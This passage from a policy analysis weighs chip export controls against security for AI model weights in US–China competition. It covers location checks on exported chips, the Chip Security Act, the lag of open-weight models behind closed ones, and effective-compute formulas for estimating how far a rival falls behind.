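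Isolating a model also conflicts with selling access to it, because customers expect to reach it over the internet at any hour. An internal model such as Model 2 has no outside customers, so a company could isolate it more completely, but the staff who use it heavily would still lose time.

AI companies have begun to guard against espionage. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices, and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence community for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. Stricter checks on foreign researchers would catch some spies and false applicants, but they would also delay or deter honest ones, at a time when, by the figure Woodward and Rogoyski cite, far fewer AI researchers are moving to the United States than in 2017. Nationality is also a crude test of risk, because a disgruntled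 American could steal files too, and Anthropic warns that states and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join.

Whether these security measures are worthwhile depends on how likely a theft is and how much damage it would do. Suppose that high security slowed American research by 10%, or 1.2 months of progress a year, and that a theft would wipe out a lead of eight months, which is within the seven to ten months that The Cipher Brief gave in 2025. Security would then save more time than it lost, on average, if it cut the yearly chance of such a theft by more than 15 percentage points. The 10% is invented, and the calculation favors security by assuming that one stolen model would erase the whole lead. But it suggests that even protection that slows research considerably could be worthwhile for the country if theft is a serious possibility.

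The trade-off is worse for an individual company than for the country. If one developer accepts the slowdown and its American competitors don't, it falls behind them by 1.2 months a year, while much of the benefit of preventing a theft goes to others. Slowing down may not even protect the national lead, because China could steal a similar model from a less careful developer. Companies do have a commercial reason to keep out criminals and competitors, which is roughly what level 3 is for, but they have much less reason to pay for levels 4 and 5 on their own.

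Anthropic's policy has moved in the direction this would predict. An earlier version committed the company to reducing the risks of its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends security at roughly level 4 across the industry for models that could automate the work of top research teams, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations alone. It does promise to do ambitious research into defences against the best-resourced attackers.

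Companies are hiring specialists and adding controls unasked, but they have little reason to go as far as the country might want. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that developers could do much more and "should frankly be required to". Anthropic's position is fairly close to hers. Some of its commitments apply only if it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the same recommendations, and it thinks that, ideally, outside bodies would oversee all the relevant developers.

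## The case that each control needs the other

Supporters of each control concede that the other matters. Some people go further and treat chip controls and software security as complements, meaning that each is worth more when the other works. That claim holds better for some aims than for others.

### Four combinations

Suppose the United States has nine units of compute. A rival has six if it can buy chips freely and one if it can't. The rival's own methods get half as much out of each chip as American methods do, but it can close that gap by stealing the American ones. The nine-to-one ratio is Parrack's estimate of the current American advantage over China, and the other numbers are invented.

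| Can the rival buy chips? | Is American software secure? | What the rival can do | Rival's effective compute (United States = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Copy the best models and methods, run them widely and train successors | 6 |
| Yes | Yes | Train its own models with weaker methods and run them widely | 3 |
| No | No | Copy the best models and methods, but run few copies and train little | 1 |
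| No | Yes | Train weaker models and run few copies of them | 0.5 |

On this arithmetic, neither control needs the other. Denying the rival chips cuts its effective compute to a sixth, and keeping the American methods secret halves it. Each control has the same proportional effect whether or not the other works.

A rival can get a frontier model by stealing its weights or by training a similar one, and each control addresses only one of these routes. Chip controls can't keep a rival's best model behind unless the weights are secure, because the rival could steal the best American model even if its own effective compute could never have produced it. Securing the weights won't keep the rival behind for long either if it can buy enough chips to train something similar. A government therefore needs both controls if it wants to keep a long lead at the frontier or deny a rival a dangerous capability.

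Chip export controls depend much less on software security when the aim is to limit how widely a rival uses AI, because security affects only how good the rival's few copies are.

Each control also affects the other more directly. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on AI competition between the United States and China, argues that tighter limits on Chinese compute could make distillation harder, because distillation takes chips. But a shortage of chips also gives a rival more reason to steal.

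### Who argues for both

Anthropic's paper is the clearest statement of the combined view. It says that Chinese developers have kept close to the frontier through two workarounds. They get American compute by smuggling chips and using data centres abroad, and they benefit from American models by distilling them and using them as research tools. The paper then describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has largely closed both routes and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, both routes are still open and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

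Those are the two extreme cases in the table. Anthropic doesn't estimate what would happen if the United States closed only one of the routes, so the paper can't show that either control would fail alone. Anthropic also puts more weight on chips. It calls talent, data and better algorithms "irrelevant if the compute is insufficient", and its recommendations address smuggling, foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment first, then restricting access to models, then promoting American AI exports.

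None of the recommendations covers the theft of model weights, although three months later Anthropic said that no frontier developer could yet stop the most capable state attackers. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies it wants to hold back.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, combines the controls for a different purpose, mainly to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Its proposed nonproliferation policy, modelled partly on the handling of nuclear material, would track advanced chips and protect model weights. For rival states, it relies more on deterrence, because each state could sabotage another's attempt to gain a decisive advantage through AI. Its argument for using both controls is therefore mostly about denying access to a dangerous capability, and the case for needing both is strong for that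 purpose.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also covers both chip export controls and software security. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks on AI chips, notes that the plan directs officials to explore them. The plan also calls for agencies to help developers protect their work from hackers and insiders. But it encourages American companies to publish open-weight models, which security can't protect.

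A more ambitious proposal would use access to chips to enforce security. Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that governments let a company assemble a very large cluster of chips only if it accepts oversight, including increasingly strict rules on protecting model weights. Countries without a certified system of regulation couldn't import the most advanced chips.

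Belfield thinks the supply chain is concentrated enough for this. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies, whereas each of the goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export rules, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Developers now lack a reason to pay for protection against states, and the proposal would give them one. It would work only while developers needed large concentrations of scarce chips. Belfield accepts that big improvements in algorithms, or in training across scattered sites, would weaken the case.

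### Chips sold abroad and the weights they run

A developer that wants to run its model in a foreign data centre normally has to put a copy of the weights there. So when the United States lets another country buy many advanced chips, it may also be adding a place from which American models can be stolen.

In a December 2024 analysis, the Carnegie Endowment examined the risk that AI exports make the technology easier to steal, particularly in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It traces the argument to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expected AI to transform the balance of power within years. A host government can get physical access to the machines, which makes it easier to steal weights, training data and research. Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015 even without the advantage of working on home soil. Chinese spies would also find it easier to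 work in the Gulf than in the United States, and Gulf programmes against disloyal insiders lag well behind those of America's Western allies.

The host could even seize the data centre, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956, and gain the chips and any weights stored there. This seems far-fetched while AI is an ordinary business, but much less so if governments come to believe, as Aschenbrenner did, that a major breakthrough is close.

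People who favour wide exports reply that a country refused American chips can turn to China. Saudi Arabia, which had faced American restrictions, expanded its joint ventures with Alibaba and SenseTime and invested $400 million in the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. A data centre that only runs trained models may not need the best chips, so a Chinese supplier wouldn't have to match Nvidia. The United States would lose both the sale and any say in how the customer protects the site.

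How much this matters depends on whether China has chips to spare. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment judged that China couldn't make enough advanced chips for itself and was unlikely to export them. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, Chinese companies could meet their needs at home by buying, smuggling or renting American chips, which would let China sell its own older ones abroad. The stricter the controls on China, the safer it would then be to restrict sales to the Gulf as well.

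The Carnegie analysis also describes a middle course in which the United States uses access to its technology to win concessions. American policy has since moved partly in that direction. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy advanced Nvidia chips if they met security and reporting requirements. Conditions like these can make it harder to pass chips on to China, but they don't remove the host government's physical access to the chips.

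A developer could reduce that risk by keeping its newest weights in the United States. The foreign data centre would run older or open-weight models, whose theft would matter little. Customers there might resent getting weaker models, but they would still have the chips, and the United States would lose less if the data centre were seized.

### How a location check works

Once a chip is abroad, the seller may have little beyond paperwork to show where it is. Anthropic cites a case in which US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced American chips to China. A location check is meant to expose such diversion by timing how long a chip takes to respond to a message.

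The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) calls for the message to come from a trusted "landmark server", a computer in a known place. In a typical design, the server sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that identifies it and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, so the time taken limits how far away the chip can be:

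d ≤ c × t / 2

Here d is the distance, t is the round-trip time and c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. The formula divides by two because the signal travels there and back. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 17 milliseconds to answer.

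A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, which could cast suspicion on an honest customer, but it can't make the chip look nearer. To fake a short distance, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and use it in a machine close to the server. Keeping the smuggled chip off the internet would be simpler. The seller would then know from the missing replies that something was wrong, but not where the chip had gone.

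A location check also can't show who is using the chip. A chip in Malaysia passes the check even if a Chinese company is renting it, so remote access needs its own rules.

Timing checks can also conflict with software security. A developer that wants to protect its weights from a state will try to isolate the machines that store them from outside networks, but a chip needs some connection to an outside network to answer a landmark server. Having inspectors visit the site and count the chips avoids this problem.

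### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require checks on advanced AI chips sold abroad. According to Legis1, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0, and the department would have 180 days to impose this requirement. Later versions of the bill allow a year.

The Michigan congressman Bill Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding one of those later versions to the annual defence bill in June. It has these main features:

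- The Commerce Department could accept periodic inspections, periodic statements from a trusted company that keeps control of the chips, or location pings. It could set different requirements for different regions and buyers.
- The department could keep a record of the location and current user of each exported chip.
- It could waive the requirements if they put an undue burden on American competitiveness and several other conditions applied, after giving Congress 30 days' notice.
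- It would have to report on whether countries could get easier export terms for chips that carry the checks.
- Nothing in the text directs the department to require physical changes to the hardware or a kill switch, which would let somebody disable a chip remotely.

The Chip Security Act might not lead to location pings at all. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Laiba Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise visits, and a smuggler who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence first. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are far too long. The requirement would apply when somebody exports or transfers a chip, so it would do little about chips already in China.

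Congress was close to passing the Act in December 2026. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July news item carried by Senator Banks's office, had reported that the Senate's defence bill would include the Act and two related proposals, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach all three. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment.

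The negotiated defence bill takes language from all three chip export bills, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). As of 9 December, both chambers still had to vote on it (Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026)). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so this one was likely to pass.

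### Objections from Nvidia and China

Nvidia argued in an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that backdoors and kill switches in chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cited the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while giving the government a way to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the government's built-in access damaged users' trust. Nvidia did accept software that monitors chips with the customer's knowledge and consent.

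This objection is strong against a kill switch but weaker against a location ping, which can't turn a chip off. Any extra channel into a machine still needs protecting, though. Campaigners reply in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the June text says only that the Act doesn't direct the Commerce Department to require them, which is not a ban.

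Nvidia also has some reason to fear that tracking will lead to remote control. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, plans a stricter bill that would require an advanced chip to have a licence to operate, which would be verified before the chip could connect. Newsroom America describes his plans in *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

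The argument that chips can't be tracked now looks weak. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that it could meet them, though they put nothing in writing and Nvidia hasn't confirmed it. Nvidia then announced that certain overseas companies that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the chips' identity and location for government audits (IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026)). That is close to what the Act requires, though it doesn't prove the software would defeat a determined smuggler.

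China objects to the tracking itself. In the summer of 2025, its government summoned Nvidia over the American proposal to put tracking and positioning functions in exported chips (BusinessWorld, *Nvidia reiterates its chips have no backdoors, urges US against location verification*). A year later, Beijing denounced the plan to add the three chip bills to the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

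Beijing has an obvious interest in keeping smuggling routes open, but even a government with nothing to hide could dislike having a foreign power keep a register of where its chips are and who uses them. Customers in the Gulf could make the same complaint and have the same alternative suppliers. American officials should worry if such a register puts them off, even if losing Chinese customers doesn't bother them.

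### What to do first

If chip controls and software security are complements, the next effort should go to whichever is weaker. At the moment that is software security. The United States has several times as much compute as China, but security reviews found that OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't reliably keep out state hackers.

Supporters of the combined view have still mostly started with chips. Anthropic's recommendations start there, and so has Congress, with three chip bills in its defence package. A House committee also unanimously backed a bill against distillation, but that bill wouldn't stop anyone from stealing weights.

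Practical reasons support this order. Congress can ban a sale with a few lines of law, and most of the cost falls on Nvidia and its customers. Protecting model weights from theft by a state takes years and slows the developers' research. Exported chips are also hard to get back, so a delay in controlling them does lasting damage.

But security is slow to improve, which is a reason to start on it early. The officials who license chip exports are not the intelligence officers who would help developers catch spies, so the two controls compete less for staff than for the attention of Congress and the White House. A government that only wants to limit how widely China uses AI could reasonably focus on chips. If it also wants to keep a long lead or deny China a dangerous capability, a law on developers' security would probably help more than a fourth chip bill.

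## The case that neither control can keep a lead for long

Congress's chip bills and the proposals for guarding model weights both assume that a government can hold back the spread of AI capability for long enough to matter. Some researchers doubt this, arguing that rivals work out efficient methods themselves, read published research, hire experienced people and download open-weight models. They think a government that guarded every chip and every file would still be only a few months ahead. Most of them see some use for controls but would put more effort elsewhere.

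### How capability spreads without theft

A developer short of chips has a strong reason to look for methods that need fewer of them. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a House committee, Chan (2026) describes several that Chinese companies use. A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its network for each token, which reduces the computing needed for each answer. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, so going from eight bits to four would halve the size of Kimi K3's file. American companies also work on efficiency, but Chan thinks efficiency is much more central to Chinese research, largely out of necessity.

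Chinese developers publish much of this work, often in a technical report released with the weights. Chan adds that as many as half of the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were Chinese in 2022. Better security at OpenAI or Anthropic can't keep a method from Chinese developers if someone in China discovered it.

Secrecy is also hard to combine with an international workforce. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser 2026), a Lawfare essay, cites a count by the think tank MacroPolo in which more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad. At the leading companies, up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born. The United States therefore can't keep its best methods from foreigners without losing many of the people who develop them, though these figures aren't evidence that foreign-born staff leak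 secrets.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models bypass both controls. Someone who downloads one hasn't stolen anything and doesn't need the chips that trained it, and American export law can do little to restrict weights that a Chinese company publishes.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the number of days between a publicly available closed model first reaching a given score on a common index and the release of the weights of an open model that matches it. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, was 64 days behind. Three releases are too few to establish a trend, but the gap shows no sign of widening. The figures leave out private models, so the true distance from the frontier may be longer.

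Other measures give longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of the tasks that models can complete. For hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier.

A lag of a few months also matters more than it used to, because the models that are behind are now useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, but they think Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

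Beijing might still stop Chinese companies from publishing their best models. The Straits Times reported in July that officials had discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026). Webster (*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026) notes that Xi Jinping endorsed open source that month but also called for "security and controllability", and concludes that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance them. Fedasiuk (*The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, 2026) expects the most powerful Chinese models to stop being freely downloadable, though Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro a month after he wrote that.

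If Beijing did close them off, China would still have the models, but everyone else would have to wait about six months for similar ones, up from about three. The wait would not be longer than that because American companies publish weights too. Raschka finds that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December.

### Ding's argument that wide use matters more than being first

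Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questions whether being first matters much. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that countries gain power from a general-purpose technology by using it throughout their economies. Such technologies, like electricity, keep improving, have uses in most industries and work well with other inventions.

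*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with Ding's reply, covers his historical cases. Britain led the First Industrial Revolution because mechanisation spread across many of its industries. Germany had the leading chemists of the late nineteenth century, but the United States did better by spreading machine tools and basic chemical processes widely. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, yet computers spread further and faster through the American economy. Ding attributes much of the difference to education and training that produce many competent engineers rather than a few brilliant ones.

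He thinks that the United States is well placed to spread AI in this way, but that its policymakers are fixated on stopping inventions from leaking to China. He wants them to at least avoid shutting out Chinese students, who add to America's supply of AI engineers.

Daniel Drezner objects that Ding's theory works mainly in hindsight, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. He adds that the benefits can take decades to appear, which is longer than most politicians plan for. Ding replies that researchers can get some early indication from patents, by counting how many fields use a technology's vocabulary. David Kang explains the Japanese case differently, arguing that Japan had too few people to overtake the United States. Ding answers that Japan's economy reached 71% of the size of America's in the early 1990s, so the challenge was real.

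Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers so quickly. If AI agents can do the work of missing engineers, a country's use of AI may depend less on its universities and more on how many agents its chips can run. Ding's thesis would then be a reason to keep chip controls, since they limit the wide use of AI that he thinks makes a country powerful.

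### How far the critics would go

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, is the most opposed to controls. It argued in May 2026 that AI has no finish line that would give the winner lasting power, and that American companies stay ahead by selling worldwide and spending the profits on research. It cites an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that export controls since 2010 have cost the affected American companies $158 billion in market value and the Chinese targets $18 billion. The estimate covers more than AI chips, and it doesn't measure how the controls affected security.

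The group also doubts that a lead of six or nine months would decide a war. The United States had better chips, aircraft and intelligence than Iran, but it could neither force the Iranian government to surrender nor keep the Strait of Hormuz open. This shows that a technological lead may not be enough to win, but not that it makes no difference.

Graylin and Rosenwasser worry mainly about controls on models. When the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's two most capable models in June 2026, the company couldn't sort its users by nationality and withdrew the models for everyone. Z.ai released an open-weight model the next day and advertised it as free of borders, and Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the timing as deliberate. Z.ai can't have trained a model overnight, so the order only helped it market the model, but foreign customers learned that they could lose an American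 model without warning.

Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* accepts that controls buy time but argues that they can no longer determine who leads. It reports that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, though it concedes that downloads are not the same as products or revenue. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also argues that chips are no longer a permanent choke point, but it recommends adding more controls.

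| Source | What to do with chip controls | What else to do |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Governance Project | Stop relying on them | Sell American technology worldwide |
| Graylin and Rosenwasser | Treat them as a warning, not a model to copy | Keep American models open to the world and regulate AI at home |
| Just Security | Keep them for the most sensitive technology | Publish competitive open-weight models and attract talent |
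| Chan | Keep them, but use them selectively | Build power supply and fund open-weight models and academic compute |
| Chatham House | Keep them as one layer of several | Limit large training runs, restrict how people use models, and check who rents chips |

Chatham House reasons that a rival would find it much harder to get round three kinds of restriction than one. That is probably true for closed models, but someone who runs downloaded weights on their own chips isn't bound by rules on which questions a model may answer or by a cloud company's identity checks. Chatham House also says the layers would work only if allies adopted them together, and it calls American policy too erratic for allies to plan around. Some are already looking elsewhere. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that Singapore built its national model on Alibaba's Qwen.

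### Beijing's position

After the November 2026 rule on remote access, China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and interfering in trade between China and other countries. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to the state newspaper Global Times in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

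Beijing also objects to measures against copying. In July the ministry said American accusations of distillation had no factual basis and called the threatened sanctions "AI hegemony" (Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026)). In October it rejected sanctions over alleged theft of trade secrets and credited Chinese progress to basic research and sustained investment (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)).

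China has shown that it will retaliate. Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) reports that China responded to other American measures in August with tighter controls on exports of drone parts to the United States and a security investigation into imported printers and copiers, among other steps. China could do far more damage with rare earths, since it refines roughly 90% of the world's supply.

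Chinese state media also argue that the controls speed up self-reliance. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao 2026) cites one analyst who says that a long halt in Nvidia's shipments could hasten the move to Chinese chips, and another who admits that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time". Both can be right if the controls hurt China now and help its chip industry later, which is roughly what Chan believes. He reports that Chinese chips had nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held at least 90% before 2023. But domestic companies can gain market share simply because a foreign competitor has to leave.

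*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, projects how many times more compute the United States will have in 2030 than Chinese companies can use, including compute they rent. The projections can be used to put rough numbers on this argument.

| Chinese chip production | Looser controls, with rental through American cloud companies | Strict enforcement |
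|---|---|---|
| Grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times |
| Grows quickly | 3 times | 5 times |

For any given level of Chinese production, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead. But if strict enforcement caused Chinese production to grow quickly, and looser controls would have kept it slow, the gap in 2030 would be five to one under either policy. Strict enforcement would still give the United States a larger lead in the meantime, because Rhodium expects it to widen the gap to twelve to one in 2027.

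### What critics would do instead

Ding would train more engineers. Chan would make it easier to build and connect power plants, because American data centres are running short of electricity. He would also consider paying American companies to develop open-weight models, so that foreign developers have an alternative to Chinese ones.

Graylin and Rosenwasser want more regulation at home and reject the argument that it would give China the lead. Chinese developers have to pass a security assessment before they offer a model to the public, and more than 700 models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025. This is good evidence that a fast-moving industry can tolerate review before release, but weaker evidence that such review makes models safe, since Chan reports that American evaluators found the safeguards on Chinese models easier to bypass.

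If dangerous skills are going to spread, governments also need defences that work against attackers who have those skills. Defenders could use the best closed models to find and fix software flaws before open-weight models catch up. A head start of six or seven months is useful for software that updates itself, but not for old equipment in hospitals and power stations. Biological defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling vaccines, take longer to build, so governments would have to start well before a dangerous model appeared.

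The United States and China have also begun to negotiate over AI, agreeing in September 2026 to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting incidents (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). On 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). That was three days after the United States tightened its chip controls and two days after Beijing threatened to retaliate, so the dispute over chips didn't prevent an agreement. Guardrails could matter a good deal against terrorists and criminals, whom neither government wants to help, but the two leaders have yet to show what theirs require.

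### What a delay is worth

Supporters of controls reply that even a temporary delay can be valuable. Tarun Chhabra, a technology official in the Biden White House, presented the controls on chipmaking equipment as a way to use the years before China can make its own, in a ChinaTalk interview from around the start of 2025 (*Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*). Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what the controls are meant to achieve.

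The critics' case is strongest when the goal is to deny a rival a dangerous capability. Once somebody publishes a model with that capability, neither chip controls nor software security can reverse the release. Until then, both can delay the capability's spread, but the delay is useful only if defenders act in time.

The case is weaker if the aim is to stay ahead at the frontier. Rivals may match each American model within months, but by then American developers have usually released a better one, so the United States could stay a few months ahead for years. Rhodium thinks the value of such a lead depends on what happens when AI systems can build their successors without human help. A few months could become a decisive advantage if progress then speeds up sharply, but if the effects are gradual, the Internet Governance Project is probably right that a short lead won't matter much.

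The critics' arguments are weakest against the aim of limiting how widely a rival uses AI. Chhabra pointed out that wider adoption takes more compute, even when the model is free to download. Tao cites an official estimate that more than 700 million people in China had already used generative AI by the end of June 2026, but occasional questions to a chatbot need far less computing than agents that work all day.

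## Can better software make up for fewer chips?

How long chip controls delay a country's AI development depends largely on how far better software can make up for missing chips. In the simplest model the two are interchangeable, so a developer with half as many chips as its competitor does just as well if its methods are twice as efficient. This makes it easy to calculate how many months a chip shortage sets a country back, and how many of those months it would regain with stolen research. But the model probably overstates how easily software can replace chips, because some of the most important methods work best for developers that already have a lot of compute.

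### The lag formula

Analysts usually start with effective compute, which as a formula is:

E = C × A

C is the compute that goes into training a model, and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to some older method. If the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a follower's lag in years is:

lag = log(E<sub>leader</sub> ÷ E<sub>follower</sub>) ÷ log(g)

This is the time since the leader had as much effective compute as the follower has now.

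In a hypothetical case, the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year, and the follower has equally good methods but only a fifth of the chips. The follower is then log 5 ÷ log 10, or about 0.70 years (8.4 months), behind. If its methods instead need three times as much compute for the same result, the gap grows by log 3 ÷ log 10 years, or 5.7 months, to 14.1 months. Stealing all the leader's methods would remove those 5.7 months, but the follower would still be 8.4 months behind because the leader has five times the chips.

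Faster progress shortens the lag. If effective compute grew a hundredfold a year, the same shortage of chips would put the follower only 4.2 months behind, but the leader's models would improve as much in that time as they would in 8.4 months at the slower rate. The lag stays constant only while both sides grow at the same rate. If the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year and the follower's grows eightfold, the follower falls another 1.2 months behind every year.

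### How fast effective compute grows

New AI computing capacity worldwide is doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The leading companies are expanding faster. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

Estimates of software progress vary far more. Most concern pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to reason, follow instructions and carry out tasks. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the pre-training compute needed for a given level of ability fell about threefold a year. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that the rate was about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress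 (v2)* (2026).

Some newer estimates are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracks the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far. MIRI wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI development. Anson Ho reviews most of this work, including *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), in Epoch AI's February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and guesses about tenfold a year. Ho says this guess might change from day to day.

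| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in the compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Mostly pre-training | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Models from 2023 to 2025, including post-training | 16-fold to 60-fold | |
| Epoch AI, Ho's guess | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

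With physical compute growing threefold a year, Ho's range implies that a fivefold shortage of chips sets a developer back 3.9 to 10.8 months, with a central guess of 5.7 months.

The range is wide partly because good data are scarce. Companies often don't disclose how much compute they used, and almost nobody outside them knows how much goes into post-training. Estimates based on a handful of models can therefore be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would be a more than 200-million-fold improvement in software. Statistical models give steadier estimates, but Ho admits that one of his own assumed that every company had equally good methods at any given time, which can't be taken for granted in a debate about the value of secrets.

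The estimates also mix up progress in reproducing existing abilities with progress at the frontier. MIRI measures how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability falls, which may happen faster than the frontier advances. Distillation, for instance, lets a follower match an existing model with much less compute, but it doesn't advance the frontier. The lag formula doesn't separate the two kinds of progress because it has only one A for each developer.

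### What cheaper training does for leaders and followers

Better software doesn't close a gap between developers if they all have it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model.

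If the cost of training falls tenfold, a developer with $10 million can train a model that used to cost $100 million. That only matches what a developer with $100 million could train before. The larger developer can now train a model that would have cost $1 billion, and it is the first to find out what such a model can do.

More efficient software undermines chip controls much faster if the aim is to deny a rival some fixed ability than if it is to stay ahead. In *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?*, Hampton (2025) took the 10<sup>26</sup> operations in President Biden's executive order as a stand-in for a dangerous level of ability, and thought that China might match that level within a few years through better algorithms alone.

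Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), another essay by Ho, estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. A developer limited to that much compute would need methods 25 times as efficient to match what 10<sup>26</sup> operations would produce today. It would have them in just under three years if efficiency improved threefold a year, or in about 17 months if it improved tenfold a year.

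A lead also matters less when performance on a task has a ceiling. Software could read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so a better model adds almost nothing and latecomers catch up. But in direct contests such as lawsuits and stock trading, Pilz and colleagues expect that even a small advantage could bring large gains. Hacking probably fits both patterns. An attacker who can already get into an old hospital network gains little from a better model, but the hospital gains a lot if its own model finds the flaws first.

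### Whether followers can innovate or copy their way out

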